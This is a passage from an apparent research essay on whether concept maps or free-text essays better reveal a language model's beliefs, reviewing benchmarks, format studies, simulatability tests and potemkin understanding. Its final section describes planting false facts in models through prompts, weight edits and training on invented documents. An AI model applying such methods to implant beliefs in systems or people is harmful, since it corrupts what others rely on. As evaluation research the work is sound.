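The 20 entities that seemed to be missing from the second Babylon run are some evidence for incomplete sampling. Five were there under different names. Ten were missing because the crawl never reached the entity that had led to them in the first run, and three because the model left out the connecting triple or the crawl didn't find that entity under the same name. The last two were there, but the model had classed them as plain values rather than named entities. None of these cases required the model to contradict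 itself. But they don't rule out unstable beliefs, because the researchers traced why names were missing and didn't check whether the statements in the two runs agreed.

An auditor could check that without querying the model again, because Giordano and Razniewski have published their data. Some relations allow only one correct value, such as the year in which Hammurabi's reign began. The model's answer is unstable if different runs give different years, but if only one run mentions a year, the others have merely omitted it. Plain values such as dates had the lowest exact overlap between the Babylon runs, at 0.26, so the auditor could start there, though some of the differences may be in how the model writes a date.

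A more direct test is to ask the model about the triples. The auditor could sample both the 32,461 Babylon triples that appeared in one run and the 1,160 that appeared in all ten, turn each sampled triple into a full statement, and ask in several new conversations, with different wording, whether it is true. They should also include false versions, such as the same statement about a different king, to catch a model that tends to agree with everything, as Macaw did.

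If the model accepted the single-run triples almost as consistently as the recurring ones and rejected the false versions, each crawl would have collected an incomplete sample of stable beliefs. If its verdict on a triple changed from one conversation to the next, it would have no settled belief about that triple. If it consistently rejected a triple it had written itself, the triple was probably a guess, and the auditor should not count it as a belief.

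Triples that appear in only one run are probably a mixture of stable beliefs and guesses. Gekhman and colleagues found that models are generally better at judging answers than at producing them, so many of these triples may be stable beliefs. But the entities that recurred least were the obscure ones, about which a model is more likely to be guessing.

A map of the seasons should vary less than these databases because a model can draw it in a single answer, whereas one omitted entity in a crawl can remove everything that would have followed from it. An auditor could request the map ten times with the same list of terms and count how often each link appears. Suppose the distance link appears on three of the ten maps. The auditor would then ask in ten new conversations whether Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. If the answer was yes every time, the link would belong on the map,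 even though it was missing from most of the ten. If the answer was yes only three or four times, the auditor should record that the model has no settled view.

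## Whether a map reveals more than free text

Even if a model draws the same seasons map every time, an essay might reveal more about what it believes, because a triple such as (day length, contributes to, seasons) leaves out exceptions, timing and uncertainty. In an essay, the model could add that days at the equator last about 12 hours all year, so day length contributes almost nothing there. It could mention that the hottest weather usually comes weeks after the longest day, because land and sea warm up slowly. It could also say that it isn't sure how much of summer's warmth comes from longer days and how much from a higher Sun.

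A map makes some omissions and errors easier to find than free text does. If the auditor supplies "day length" as a term and the model leaves it unconnected, the gap is obvious, whereas a reader could miss the same omission in a smooth essay on axial tilt. A program can also search a thousand maps for links from distance to the seasons, or for pairs of links that break a rule. To search essays this way, the auditor would first have to translate them into propositions, and the translation could drop the conditions attached to a claim.

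A map could reveal more than free text, or less, either because the model includes different content in it or because readers find the same content easier or harder to use. A fair comparison has to separate these two effects.

### Maps and essays by students

McClure and colleagues argue that an essay mark depends partly on how well the student writes, while drawing a map takes simpler skills. This gives teachers a reason to prefer maps, but it may not apply to language models, which write fluently enough that poor writing rarely hides what they know. McClure and colleagues also expect maps to be better at exposing omissions and distortions. Their study didn't test this, because it compared the map scores with each map's similarity to the professor's map, not with essays.

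*Comparing several human and computer based methods* describes a study in which pairs of students researched a science topic online and drew a map of it, and each student later wrote a short essay from the map. Computer scores correlated with human judgements at 0.84 for the qualitative aspects of the maps, 0.65 for the quantitative aspects and 0.71 for the content of the essays. Software can therefore mark both forms roughly as people do, but these correlations don't show which form revealed more about a student's knowledge. The two forms also weren't independent, because the students wrote the essays from the maps.

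A more elaborate map isn't necessarily a better one either. *Concept Maps for Improved Science Reasoning and Writing* describes a course in which undergraduates planned their theses with maps instead of outlines, then revised the maps after peer review and again at the end of the semester. Many students simplified their maps, and the researchers found no correlation between added complexity and improvement in scientific reasoning or writing. These maps were plans for an argument, not tests of knowledge, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's longest map reveals the most.

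The clearest evidence about form comes from a comparison between two kinds of map. *Comparison of the Reliability and Validity of Scores From Two Concept-Mapping Techniques* (Ruiz-Primo, Schultz and colleagues, 1998), the study of 152 students in the previous section, concluded that drawing a map from scratch reflected the differences between students better than filling in blanks. A tester who supplies most of the structure also supplies some of the knowledge, so an auditor who wants to find gaps should supply as little structure as possible.

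### Loose and strict triples

Researchers have tested the effect of structure more thoroughly in language models. The main source is *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), which introduces the BeQu benchmark. Its main set has 10,000 entities picked at random from Wikipedia. The researchers ran their main tests on 500 of these, asking each of 20 models to list as many facts as it could about each entity, as triples.

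To check the answers, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each entity, and had Llama 4 Scout extract about 110 reference triples from them. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then judged the answers in two directions:

- Precision is the share of the model's triples that the evidence supports. The judge sees one triple and the ten most relevant passages.
- Recall is the share of the reference triples that the model covered. The judge sees one reference triple and everything the model wrote about that entity.

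The judge agreed with people on 84% of 100 precision decisions and 75% of 100 recall decisions. It also accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia itself, but only 2.2% when the researchers replaced the objects in those triples with objects from other entities.

Giordano and Razniewski also tried six prompts on three of the models. One was the open prompt from the GPTKB crawls, which lets the model invent its own relations. Another was Cohen and colleagues' two-step method, which asks for relations first and then objects. The other four told the model to follow the conventions of either Wikidata or Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages, with or without a fixed list of permitted relations.

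The strictest Schema.org prompt gave every model its highest precision. The table compares it with the open prompt, using figures for the open prompt from a parallel experiment with the same settings:

| Model | Precision, open prompt | Recall, open prompt | Precision, Schema.org list | Recall, Schema.org list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 25.9% | 83.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.4% | 26.7% | 75.0% | 12.6% |

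The third model, Llama 4 Scout, had such low recall that it could not fall much. It recovered between 5.4% and 7.4% of the reference triples with different versions of the open prompt, and 6.9% with the strict one.

GPT-5.4 wrote about 25 triples per entity with the open prompt and fewer than 8 with the strict one. Multiplying these counts by precision gives roughly 18 and 6 supported triples, respectively. The strict prompt made the map more precise mainly by making it much smaller. The list of permitted relations caused most of the loss, since recall largely recovered when the researchers removed it.

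A fixed list could also distort the seasons map. If the list included "causes" but not "contributes to", the model would have to overstate the role of day length or omit it. The higher precision may come partly from leaving out false beliefs, which an auditor would want to see.

All six prompts ask for triples, so these results show the effect of stricter structure, not the difference between maps and prose. The scoring couldn't have fully shown that difference either, because the reference facts are also triples, and explaining that a fact holds only under certain conditions wouldn't raise a model's score.

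### Omission and invention

None of the 20 models recovered more than 35% of the reference triples. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. GPT-5 Nano had a higher precision, 92.8%, but a recall of only 8.9%.

The low recall understates the models' knowledge. Most of the reference triples came from web page snippets, and some were irrelevant. The judge was also strict. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line.

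Other results show more directly that a model may know a fact even when it leaves out the triple. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training may have made it less likely to write about people. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low reasoning effort, compared with 15 at high effort. The higher effort raised its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% but lowered its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. The model's weights were the same at both settings, so the larger map reflects a change in what it retrieved or in how much of that it wrote down. Reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

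The researchers also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Gulf of Varennes and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The prompt included an instruction to return an empty list for anything the model didn't know.

| Model | Invented entities it described | Triples it wrote about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

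GPT-5.4 therefore omitted real people and described imaginary places under much the same instructions. A triple about the imaginary Gulf of Varennes looks just like one about the Gulf of Mexico. In prose, a model could write that it hadn't heard of the place but that the name suggests a bay, although BeQu doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would have. An auditor who relies on maps should add a few invented terms to the list and see what the model connects to them.

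### Articles instead of triples

In *LLMPEDIA*, Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski ran a similar crawl but asked for encyclopedia articles. For each subject, the model proposes an outline, writes the article from memory and marks links to other subjects, which it writes about next. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, while Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

The researchers took 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random and had GPT-4.1-nano extract up to ten claims from each. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. It supported 68.4% of the claims about them, contradicted 1.2%, and left the other 30.5% unsettled. A later paper on the project's website, also called *LLMPEDIA*, describes the model's main failure in long writing as "silence, not error". The word "silence" could mislead an auditor, because GPT-5-mini did make the unsettled claims, and it was evidence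 about them that was missing.

Saeed and Razniewski think the unsettled claims reflect knowledge that their evidence doesn't cover. The share of unsettled claims rose from 4% one step from the starting subject to 43% six steps away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or less. But invented details about an obscure person would produce the same pattern, because Wikipedia would rarely have anything to contradict them. BeQu's imaginary entities are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

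The 68.4% doesn't show whether prose is more or less accurate than triples. GPT-5-mini chose its own subjects for the encyclopedia, whereas Giordano and Razniewski chose them for BeQu, and the two projects used different judges and evidence. More importantly, the researchers scored claims extracted from the prose, which are something close to a list of triples, and the extraction instructions exclude opinions and hedged statements. If an article stated that longer days probably add to summer's warmth outside the tropics, the extracted claim might omit "probably", or the judge might skip the sentence.

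One experiment does show information in the articles that a list of facts could miss. The researchers told the models to write from a left-leaning, conservative or neutral viewpoint. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 times more per 1,000 tokens than the conservative ones. The articles were about equally accurate, with precision differing by at most 3.6 percentage points between viewpoints, so an auditor who checked only the facts could have missed the slant. But the slant came from the instructions and doesn't reveal the models' own views.

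Saeed and Razniewski also tried combining the two forms. Before writing some articles, GPT-5-mini made a fact sheet of relations and objects, like a small map, and included only facts to which it assigned a confidence of at least 0.75. In a test on 500 articles, this raised the share of supported claims from 89.5% to 93.0% and cut unsettled claims from 6.0% to 3.4%, but the articles cost about a third more to produce. This is an improvement for an encyclopedia, though an auditor would want to keep the low-confidence facts.

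Long answers can also be less accurate than short ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models about five facts on each of 600 topics. The models answered a separate question about each fact and one long question that covered all five. For nearly every model, the short and long answers about a fact were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

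Mistakes in the long answers also clustered. After three wrong facts in a row, the next fact was right only 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four right ones. Some of this may only reflect that models know certain topics better than others. Still, the results from ul Islam and colleagues are a reason for auditors to follow up long answers with separate questions. This applies to long lists of triples as well as essays, since a model writes both one token at a time.

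### Whether a required format harms the answer

Another objection to maps is that a model may think less well when it has to fill in a form. In 2024, researchers found that models solved fewer problems when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, which lays out data in named fields. Many suspected the cause was constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. More recently, researchers have attributed most of the drop to other causes.

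Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, in four formats. On the reasoning tasks, just asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of the six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Blocking tokens that would break the format had a smaller effect than the request. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average. The open models recovered most of their accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer.

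The closest comparison between structure and equivalent prose comes from Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*. One prompt told the model to fill in JSON fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach and its checked steps. Another asked for the same information in ordinary prose. On hard mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% | 88.7% |
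| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that structure hurts performance only when a model is already near its limits. The results for Haiku call for caution, because Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan's problems were harder and the form was long, and much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished. Even Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics when it answered in JSON, although the difference was only 7 problems out of 133.

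Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further in defending the software. With the prompt and the requested format held constant, blocking invalid tokens left the accuracy of their open models unchanged or improved it. They also prove that, for a given piece of reasoning, blocking can't lower the probability of the right answer if the format allows that answer. For a single choice, the rule is:

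Probability after blocking = original probability ÷ total probability of the allowed options

The condition about the format matters for belief maps. Suppose that a model chooses a label for the link between day length and seasons, with the following invented probabilities:

| Label | Original probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| causes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| contributes to | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| contributes to, except near the equator | 0.5 | 0 |

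If the software allows only the two short labels, it divides their probabilities by 0.5. The model then writes "causes" most of the time, even though the qualified answer was the most likely one before the restriction. An auditor should therefore allow every link to include a condition.

Structure makes less difference to simple decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measured how far an emotional story changed eight models' decisions to approve or deny cases. The shift was −0.8 percentage points when the models explained their decisions in free text and −0.5 points in JSON, well within the margin of error. For a topic as familiar as the seasons, a leading model probably loses little by drawing a map. To be safe, the auditor can let it write freely first, then ask it to turn the text into a map, and keep both.

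### Predicting what the model does next

Accuracy isn't the right test of which form reveals more about a model. A better one is whether someone who has read the map or the essay can predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and usually have another model make the predictions:

Gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this test on three small open models that answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. The gains below are in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

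| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A short explanation that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence that GPT-4o-mini reworded fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or part of a word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

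Free text produced both the best result and some of the weakest, so prose wasn't an advantage in itself. None of the explanations was a map, but whole sentences helped far more than isolated words, which fits the view that a reader learns little from a concept until the mapmaker links it to something.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is also less informative about the model than its size suggests. Hong and Roth found that one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and an average gain of 18.2 points when predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information useful for predicting any of the three models, such as what the passage did and didn't mention.

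Length is another problem, because longer explanations can contain more information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deals with this by training a separate predictor on each type of explanation, with the same number of unique tokens for each. The gains from explanations can also be small. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations of a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, raised prediction accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%, which removed about 11% of the errors.

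Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, also used prediction to test a map, but they inferred the map from models' responses instead of asking a model to draw it. They had models diagnose illnesses from short descriptions, then rewrite the descriptions to change one concept at a time. For example, a headache "that gets worse in the light" became a headache that began this morning. A program used many such changes to work out which concepts affected one another and the diagnosis. The concepts directly before a given concept in the resulting graph predicted it better than alternative sets did. An auditor could use such a graph as a standard for judging a map that the model draws itself.

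### An experiment that would settle it

There appears to be no published study in which the same model draws a map and writes an essay on the same topic, and researchers then score both against its behaviour or its internal activity. The existing methods are enough to run one:

1. Choose about 100 topics like the seasons, including some common misconceptions and some claims that hold only under certain conditions.
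2. Ask the model for a map and an essay on each topic, in separate conversations and with the same limit on tokens. Repeat both several times to allow for variation between attempts.
3. Turn each map into plain sentences and each essay into triples, and keep the originals.
4. In new conversations, give the model questions and tasks that depend on the same beliefs, such as the program for the Boston roof. Write these before reading any of the maps or essays.
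5. Have people or another model predict the results after seeing nothing, a map, an essay, or both.

The converted versions would separate the effects of content and presentation. If an essay helped readers more than a map did, but lost that advantage when converted to triples, the benefit probably came from the conditions and doubts that the conversion removed. If a map helped more than the same propositions written as plain sentences, the layout helped readers.

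The predictors should also see maps and essays from a different model, to remove the kind of general information that Hong and Roth found. The following results are invented:

| What the predictor sees | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy with essays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Another model's work | 64% | 70% |
| The work of the model under study | 72% | 73% |

The essays give the larger total gain, 13 points compared with 12 for the maps. But another model's essays give 10 of those 13 points, so only 3 depend on which model wrote them. For the maps, 8 of the 12 points depend on which model made them. In this case, the essays would be better for learning about the topic and the maps for learning about the model.

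A predictor who already understands astronomy will guess most of a capable model's correct answers without help, so the auditor should report results separately for questions the model gets wrong. The auditor should also separate out questions about exceptions, such as whether day length contributes to the seasons in Quito, which is almost on the equator. Prose should have the greatest advantage on these questions.

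The condition in which predictors see both the map and the essay is the most direct test of whether a map reveals more than free text. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses a similar test to check whether a model's decisions add information to its stated probabilities. Here, the auditor would predict the model's behaviour from the essay alone, then from the essay and the map together. If adding the map improved the predictions more than adding a second essay would, the map contained something the essay had left out. Starting with the map and then adding the essay would show what the essay adds.

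Single answers are noisy, so the auditor could infer one latent belief about each claim from many answers and decisions, as Smolin and Wilder do, and compare both the map and the essay with it. For an open model, the auditor could also compare them with a probe. Okcu and colleagues estimated their maze agents' beliefs from both reports and internal representations, but caution that such measurements alone don't show why an agent failed. If the map and the probe agreed on the distance claim but the essay omitted it, the auditor would have good reason to ask about distance directly. If the essay predicted the model's program for the roof better than the map or the probe did, the auditor should give the essay more weight when judging how the model will behave on that task.

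## Whether a correct map shows understanding

A model could draw an error-free map of the seasons every time and still write a program that gets the sunlight on the Boston roof wrong. In an audit, understanding has to include applying a map's propositions to cases the map doesn't cover. Ruiz-Primo makes a similar distinction for pupils, separating propositional knowledge (knowing that something is so) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something) and strategic knowledge (knowing when and why to use it). In her view, a concept map measures how well a pupil has organised propositional knowledge. Teachers need other tasks, such as hands-on experiments, to find out whether the pupil can use it.

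### Students' maps and their other test scores

If good maps reflect understanding, students who draw them should usually do well on other tests of the same subject. In the 1997 chemistry study by Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, map scores and multiple-choice scores had an average correlation of only 0.31, so one accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other.

The size of the relation varies across other studies. Ruiz-Primo reports correlations from −0.02 to 0.34 in early work by Novak and Gowin, and an average of 0.55 across her group's studies with convergence scores. For maps on which students only filled in missing concepts, she reports 0.37 in one study and 0.75 in another.

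The correlations may be modest because maps measure how students connect ideas, which multiple-choice tests miss. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which the two tests measure overlapping but somewhat different aspects of knowledge. Another explanation is that map scores partly measure skill at drawing maps. A correlation of 0.31 is consistent with either explanation. Careless scoring is a less likely cause, because the raters agreed closely.

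Researchers can try to separate the explanations by testing two topics in several ways. Klein, Chung and colleagues (2002), in *The Validity of Knowledge Mapping as a Measure of Elementary Students’ Scientific*, tested children's understanding of hearing and of vision with maps, essays and multiple-choice questions. A child's map of hearing should agree with the child's essay on hearing if maps measure knowledge, but more with the child's map of vision if they mostly measure mapping skill. The maps distinguished more competent students from less competent ones, but the comparison across topics and methods gave mixed results, so mapping skill remains a possible explanation.

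A student who knows a great deal can also draw a poor map. In *Concept mapping in problem based learning*, Johnstone and Otis (2006) expected medical students with good maps to do better in their assessments than those with poor maps, but found that they did not. Many students with apparently poor maps used them as cues to recall a much larger body of knowledge, and did well. Others with poor maps admitted that they didn't understand the material well. Johnstone and Otis suggest that a map may be like a personal diary, which other readers can easily misunderstand.

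A language model's sparse map of the seasons is ambiguous in the same way, so the auditor has to ask further questions to resolve the ambiguity. Models' skill at mapping can also cause the opposite problem. A capable model has read many textbook explanations and can arrange their contents in any format, so its map may suggest a better understanding than it shows when it uses the ideas.

### What students do while they draw

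Scores don't show how a student arrived at a map, so in *On the Cognitive Validity of Interpretations of Scores From Alternative Concept Mapping*, Ruiz-Primo, Schultz and colleagues (1999) asked six high school students and two teachers to think aloud while mapping. Each person drew a map from scratch, filled in missing concepts on a partly completed map, and filled in missing linking words on another. The researchers sorted the participants' remarks into types such as explanations, conceptual errors and checks on their own progress.

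People explained more, but also voiced more conceptual errors, when they drew a map from scratch than when they filled in blanks. The teachers and stronger students gave more explanations and made fewer of these errors than the weaker students. This supports the view that people use their understanding when they draw a map, at least when the tester leaves most of the decisions to them. One participant described filling in blanks by going to an empty box and looking at the arrows leading into it, which a person can sometimes do without thinking much about chemistry.

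The researchers expected competent people to plan their maps, but only one teacher and one strong student did so when drawing from scratch. People who more often checked their progress got lower scores. Although participants' remarks differed between tasks, scores for filling in linking words correlated at 0.89 with scores for maps drawn from scratch. With only eight people, that figure is imprecise, but it illustrates how different ways of thinking can produce nearly the same scores. An auditor could read the reasoning a model writes while it draws a map, though that reasoning can leave out what drove the answer.

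There is less evidence on whether someone can learn a good map by rote. In *Retrieval practice produces more learning than elaborative studying with concept mapping* (Karpicke and Blunt, 2011), some students drew concept maps while looking at a science text. Others read the text, put it away and wrote down what they could remember. A week later, the students who had practised recall did better, even when the test was to draw a concept map. So students can learn to produce a good map without first organising the material as one.

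This suggests that drawing a map with the text in view can be a fairly shallow exercise. It doesn't show that they had learned the maps by rote, because they also did better on questions that required inferences. Imperial College London's *What is concept mapping?* illustrates rote learning, deep learning and a failure to learn with pairs of maps about magnetic resonance imaging, which makes sense because a single good map may not show which kind of learning produced it.

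### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. A language model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would and still pass the same exam.

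To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold:

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers every question in a set meant to test understanding but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

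The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether examples fitted each concept, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. For the yes-or-no task, the researchers doubled the rate so that guessing would score 1:

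| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |

A proposition on a concept map is much like a short definition, so these results give reason to doubt that a correct link shows the model can apply the idea. A model that can explain a rhyme scheme but not follow it might also write (axial tilt, changes, sunlight angle) and then fail to calculate the angle.

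The results are less convincing as evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they measured error rates only in models. A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. Ausubel's rote learner can recite a definition but can't use it, and a person can pass a course on planetary motion and still explain the seasons by the Earth's distance from the sun. Some of the models' errors may also be disagreements about labels, since the psychology examples came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

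Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. They also ran an analysis that included a concept only if the model had both defined it and classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether the model got ten more right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. However, ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

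They also tested whether models agree with themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 1.5% and 2%.

In a broader test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about 33% of the time. One model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count such a case as a misunderstanding by the grader, but it could equally be a slip in counting generations.

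The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the rates are a poor estimate of how a current model would do. The test is still useful, and an auditor could adapt it by asking a model for a map and then giving it a few problems for each link.

### Whether related facts predict which answers hold

A model that understands a fact should also know the facts around it, and knowing them might make the model harder to talk out of its answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* tests both ideas. Its pilot study used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context to the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It switched to Jacob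 Palis after reading messages in which other speakers agreed on Palis.

Repeating a question, as an auditor might repeat a map, would not have revealed how easily these answers changed. The researchers therefore calculated a score from questions about related facts:

Neighbour consistency = *p*\* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*\* is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same figure for *m* related questions. Suppose a model always gets the original question right and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Multiplying the four gives 0.36, and the fourth root of 0.36 is about 0.77. If the model always got one of the four wrong, the score would be zero.

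The main dataset has 2,000 facts, each with about eight related ones. The researchers took only the facts that a model had answered perfectly, and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when other speakers in the conversation interfered:

| Model | Highest neighbour consistency | Lowest neighbour consistency |
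|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo2 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Agreement across related facts helped predict which answers would hold, but even the best-supported answers often changed. Adding more speakers who supported a wrong answer lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 90% to 80% on high-scoring facts and from 76% to 60% on low-scoring ones. Qwen3-Thinking also more often declined to answer questions about low-scoring facts, which may be a sensible response to conflicting information.

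These tests measure deference as well as belief. A person who is sure of an obscure official's name might still give way if several colleagues named someone else. The cause of the advantage is also uncertain. A model has more chances to learn both the original fact and the related ones when a subject is well documented, so the connections between the facts may contribute little to it.

The score needs to change for an audit of false beliefs because it counts only correct answers. A model that explained everything about the seasons by Earth's distance from the Sun would score zero. The auditor could instead count how many of the related answers follow from the distance belief.

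### Reasoning from a graph

Perhaps a model understands a map if changing the map changes the model's answers. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with graphs of possible causes. A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) summarises all the causal explanations that fit a set of data. A line has an arrow if the same end is the cause in every explanation, and no arrow if the cause differs between explanations.

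For example, suppose rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated, but each often goes with wet grass. If these are the only three variables, the arrows have to run from rain and from the sprinkler to wet grass. Now suppose A, B and C all go together, but A and C are unrelated once we know B. Causation could run from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both, so the CPDAG connects A to B and B to C with lines without arrowheads.

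Sun and colleagues gave models descriptions of which variables were related and asked whether a causal claim had to be true. Writing out a graph of the variables before answering raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.5 to 86.5. To test whether the model used the graph, they hid the description and replaced the graph with another valid one that reversed the right answer. The model's answer followed the new graph in 173 of 192 cases. When they only reordered the parts listed in the graph, the answer changed in 2 cases.

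The model can clearly reason from a graph it is given, but that doesn't mean the graph recorded something the model already believed. Sun and colleagues used variables with names such as A and B, about which a model has no earlier beliefs, and the model had just worked out its own graphs from the description.

In the same paper, when the original description was visible and contradicted the altered graph, only 28.1% of the answers followed the graph. This result is more relevant to the seasons map than the earlier one, because an auditor can't hide what the model already knows about astronomy. If an auditor showed a model a seasons map with a false link, the model's answer could similarly depend on both the map and what it had learned in training. An answer that ignored the false link would be evidence of a belief that didn't come from the map.

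A correct graph doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Sun and colleagues also tried graphs on family-relationship puzzles with two newer models from the GPT-5.6 series. Using their own graphs, the models solved 17.8% and 22.2% of the puzzles, compared with 70.6% and 55.0% when they wrote the intermediate step in prose. Even with correct graphs supplied, accuracy reached only 34%, so the models couldn't reliably use the right links to work out how two people were related, at least when the links came in this form.

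### Planting a known belief

With an ordinary model, an auditor has no independent record of its beliefs against which to check a map. Slocum and colleagues got around this by planting false facts in a model, which makes theirs the strongest test available. They used 24 facts of varying plausibility and usually planted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Type of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
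| Event before the training data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

One study compared three ways of planting a fact in a language model. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that alters the particular weights associated with a fact. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks from a world where the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

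The researchers checked whether the belief showed up in tasks that didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it, "You were just finetuned on something false", asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They then used probes to compare the model's activations for the planted claims with those for ordinary true claims.

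The three methods produced quite different results:

| Method | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | Ordinary probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Obvious errors were the main exception. Models trained on documents containing them often stopped asserting them when challenged, and the probes were less likely to classify them as true. For more plausible facts, extra reasoning made little difference. One trained model, Qwen3-32B, wrote that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still chose 450°F.

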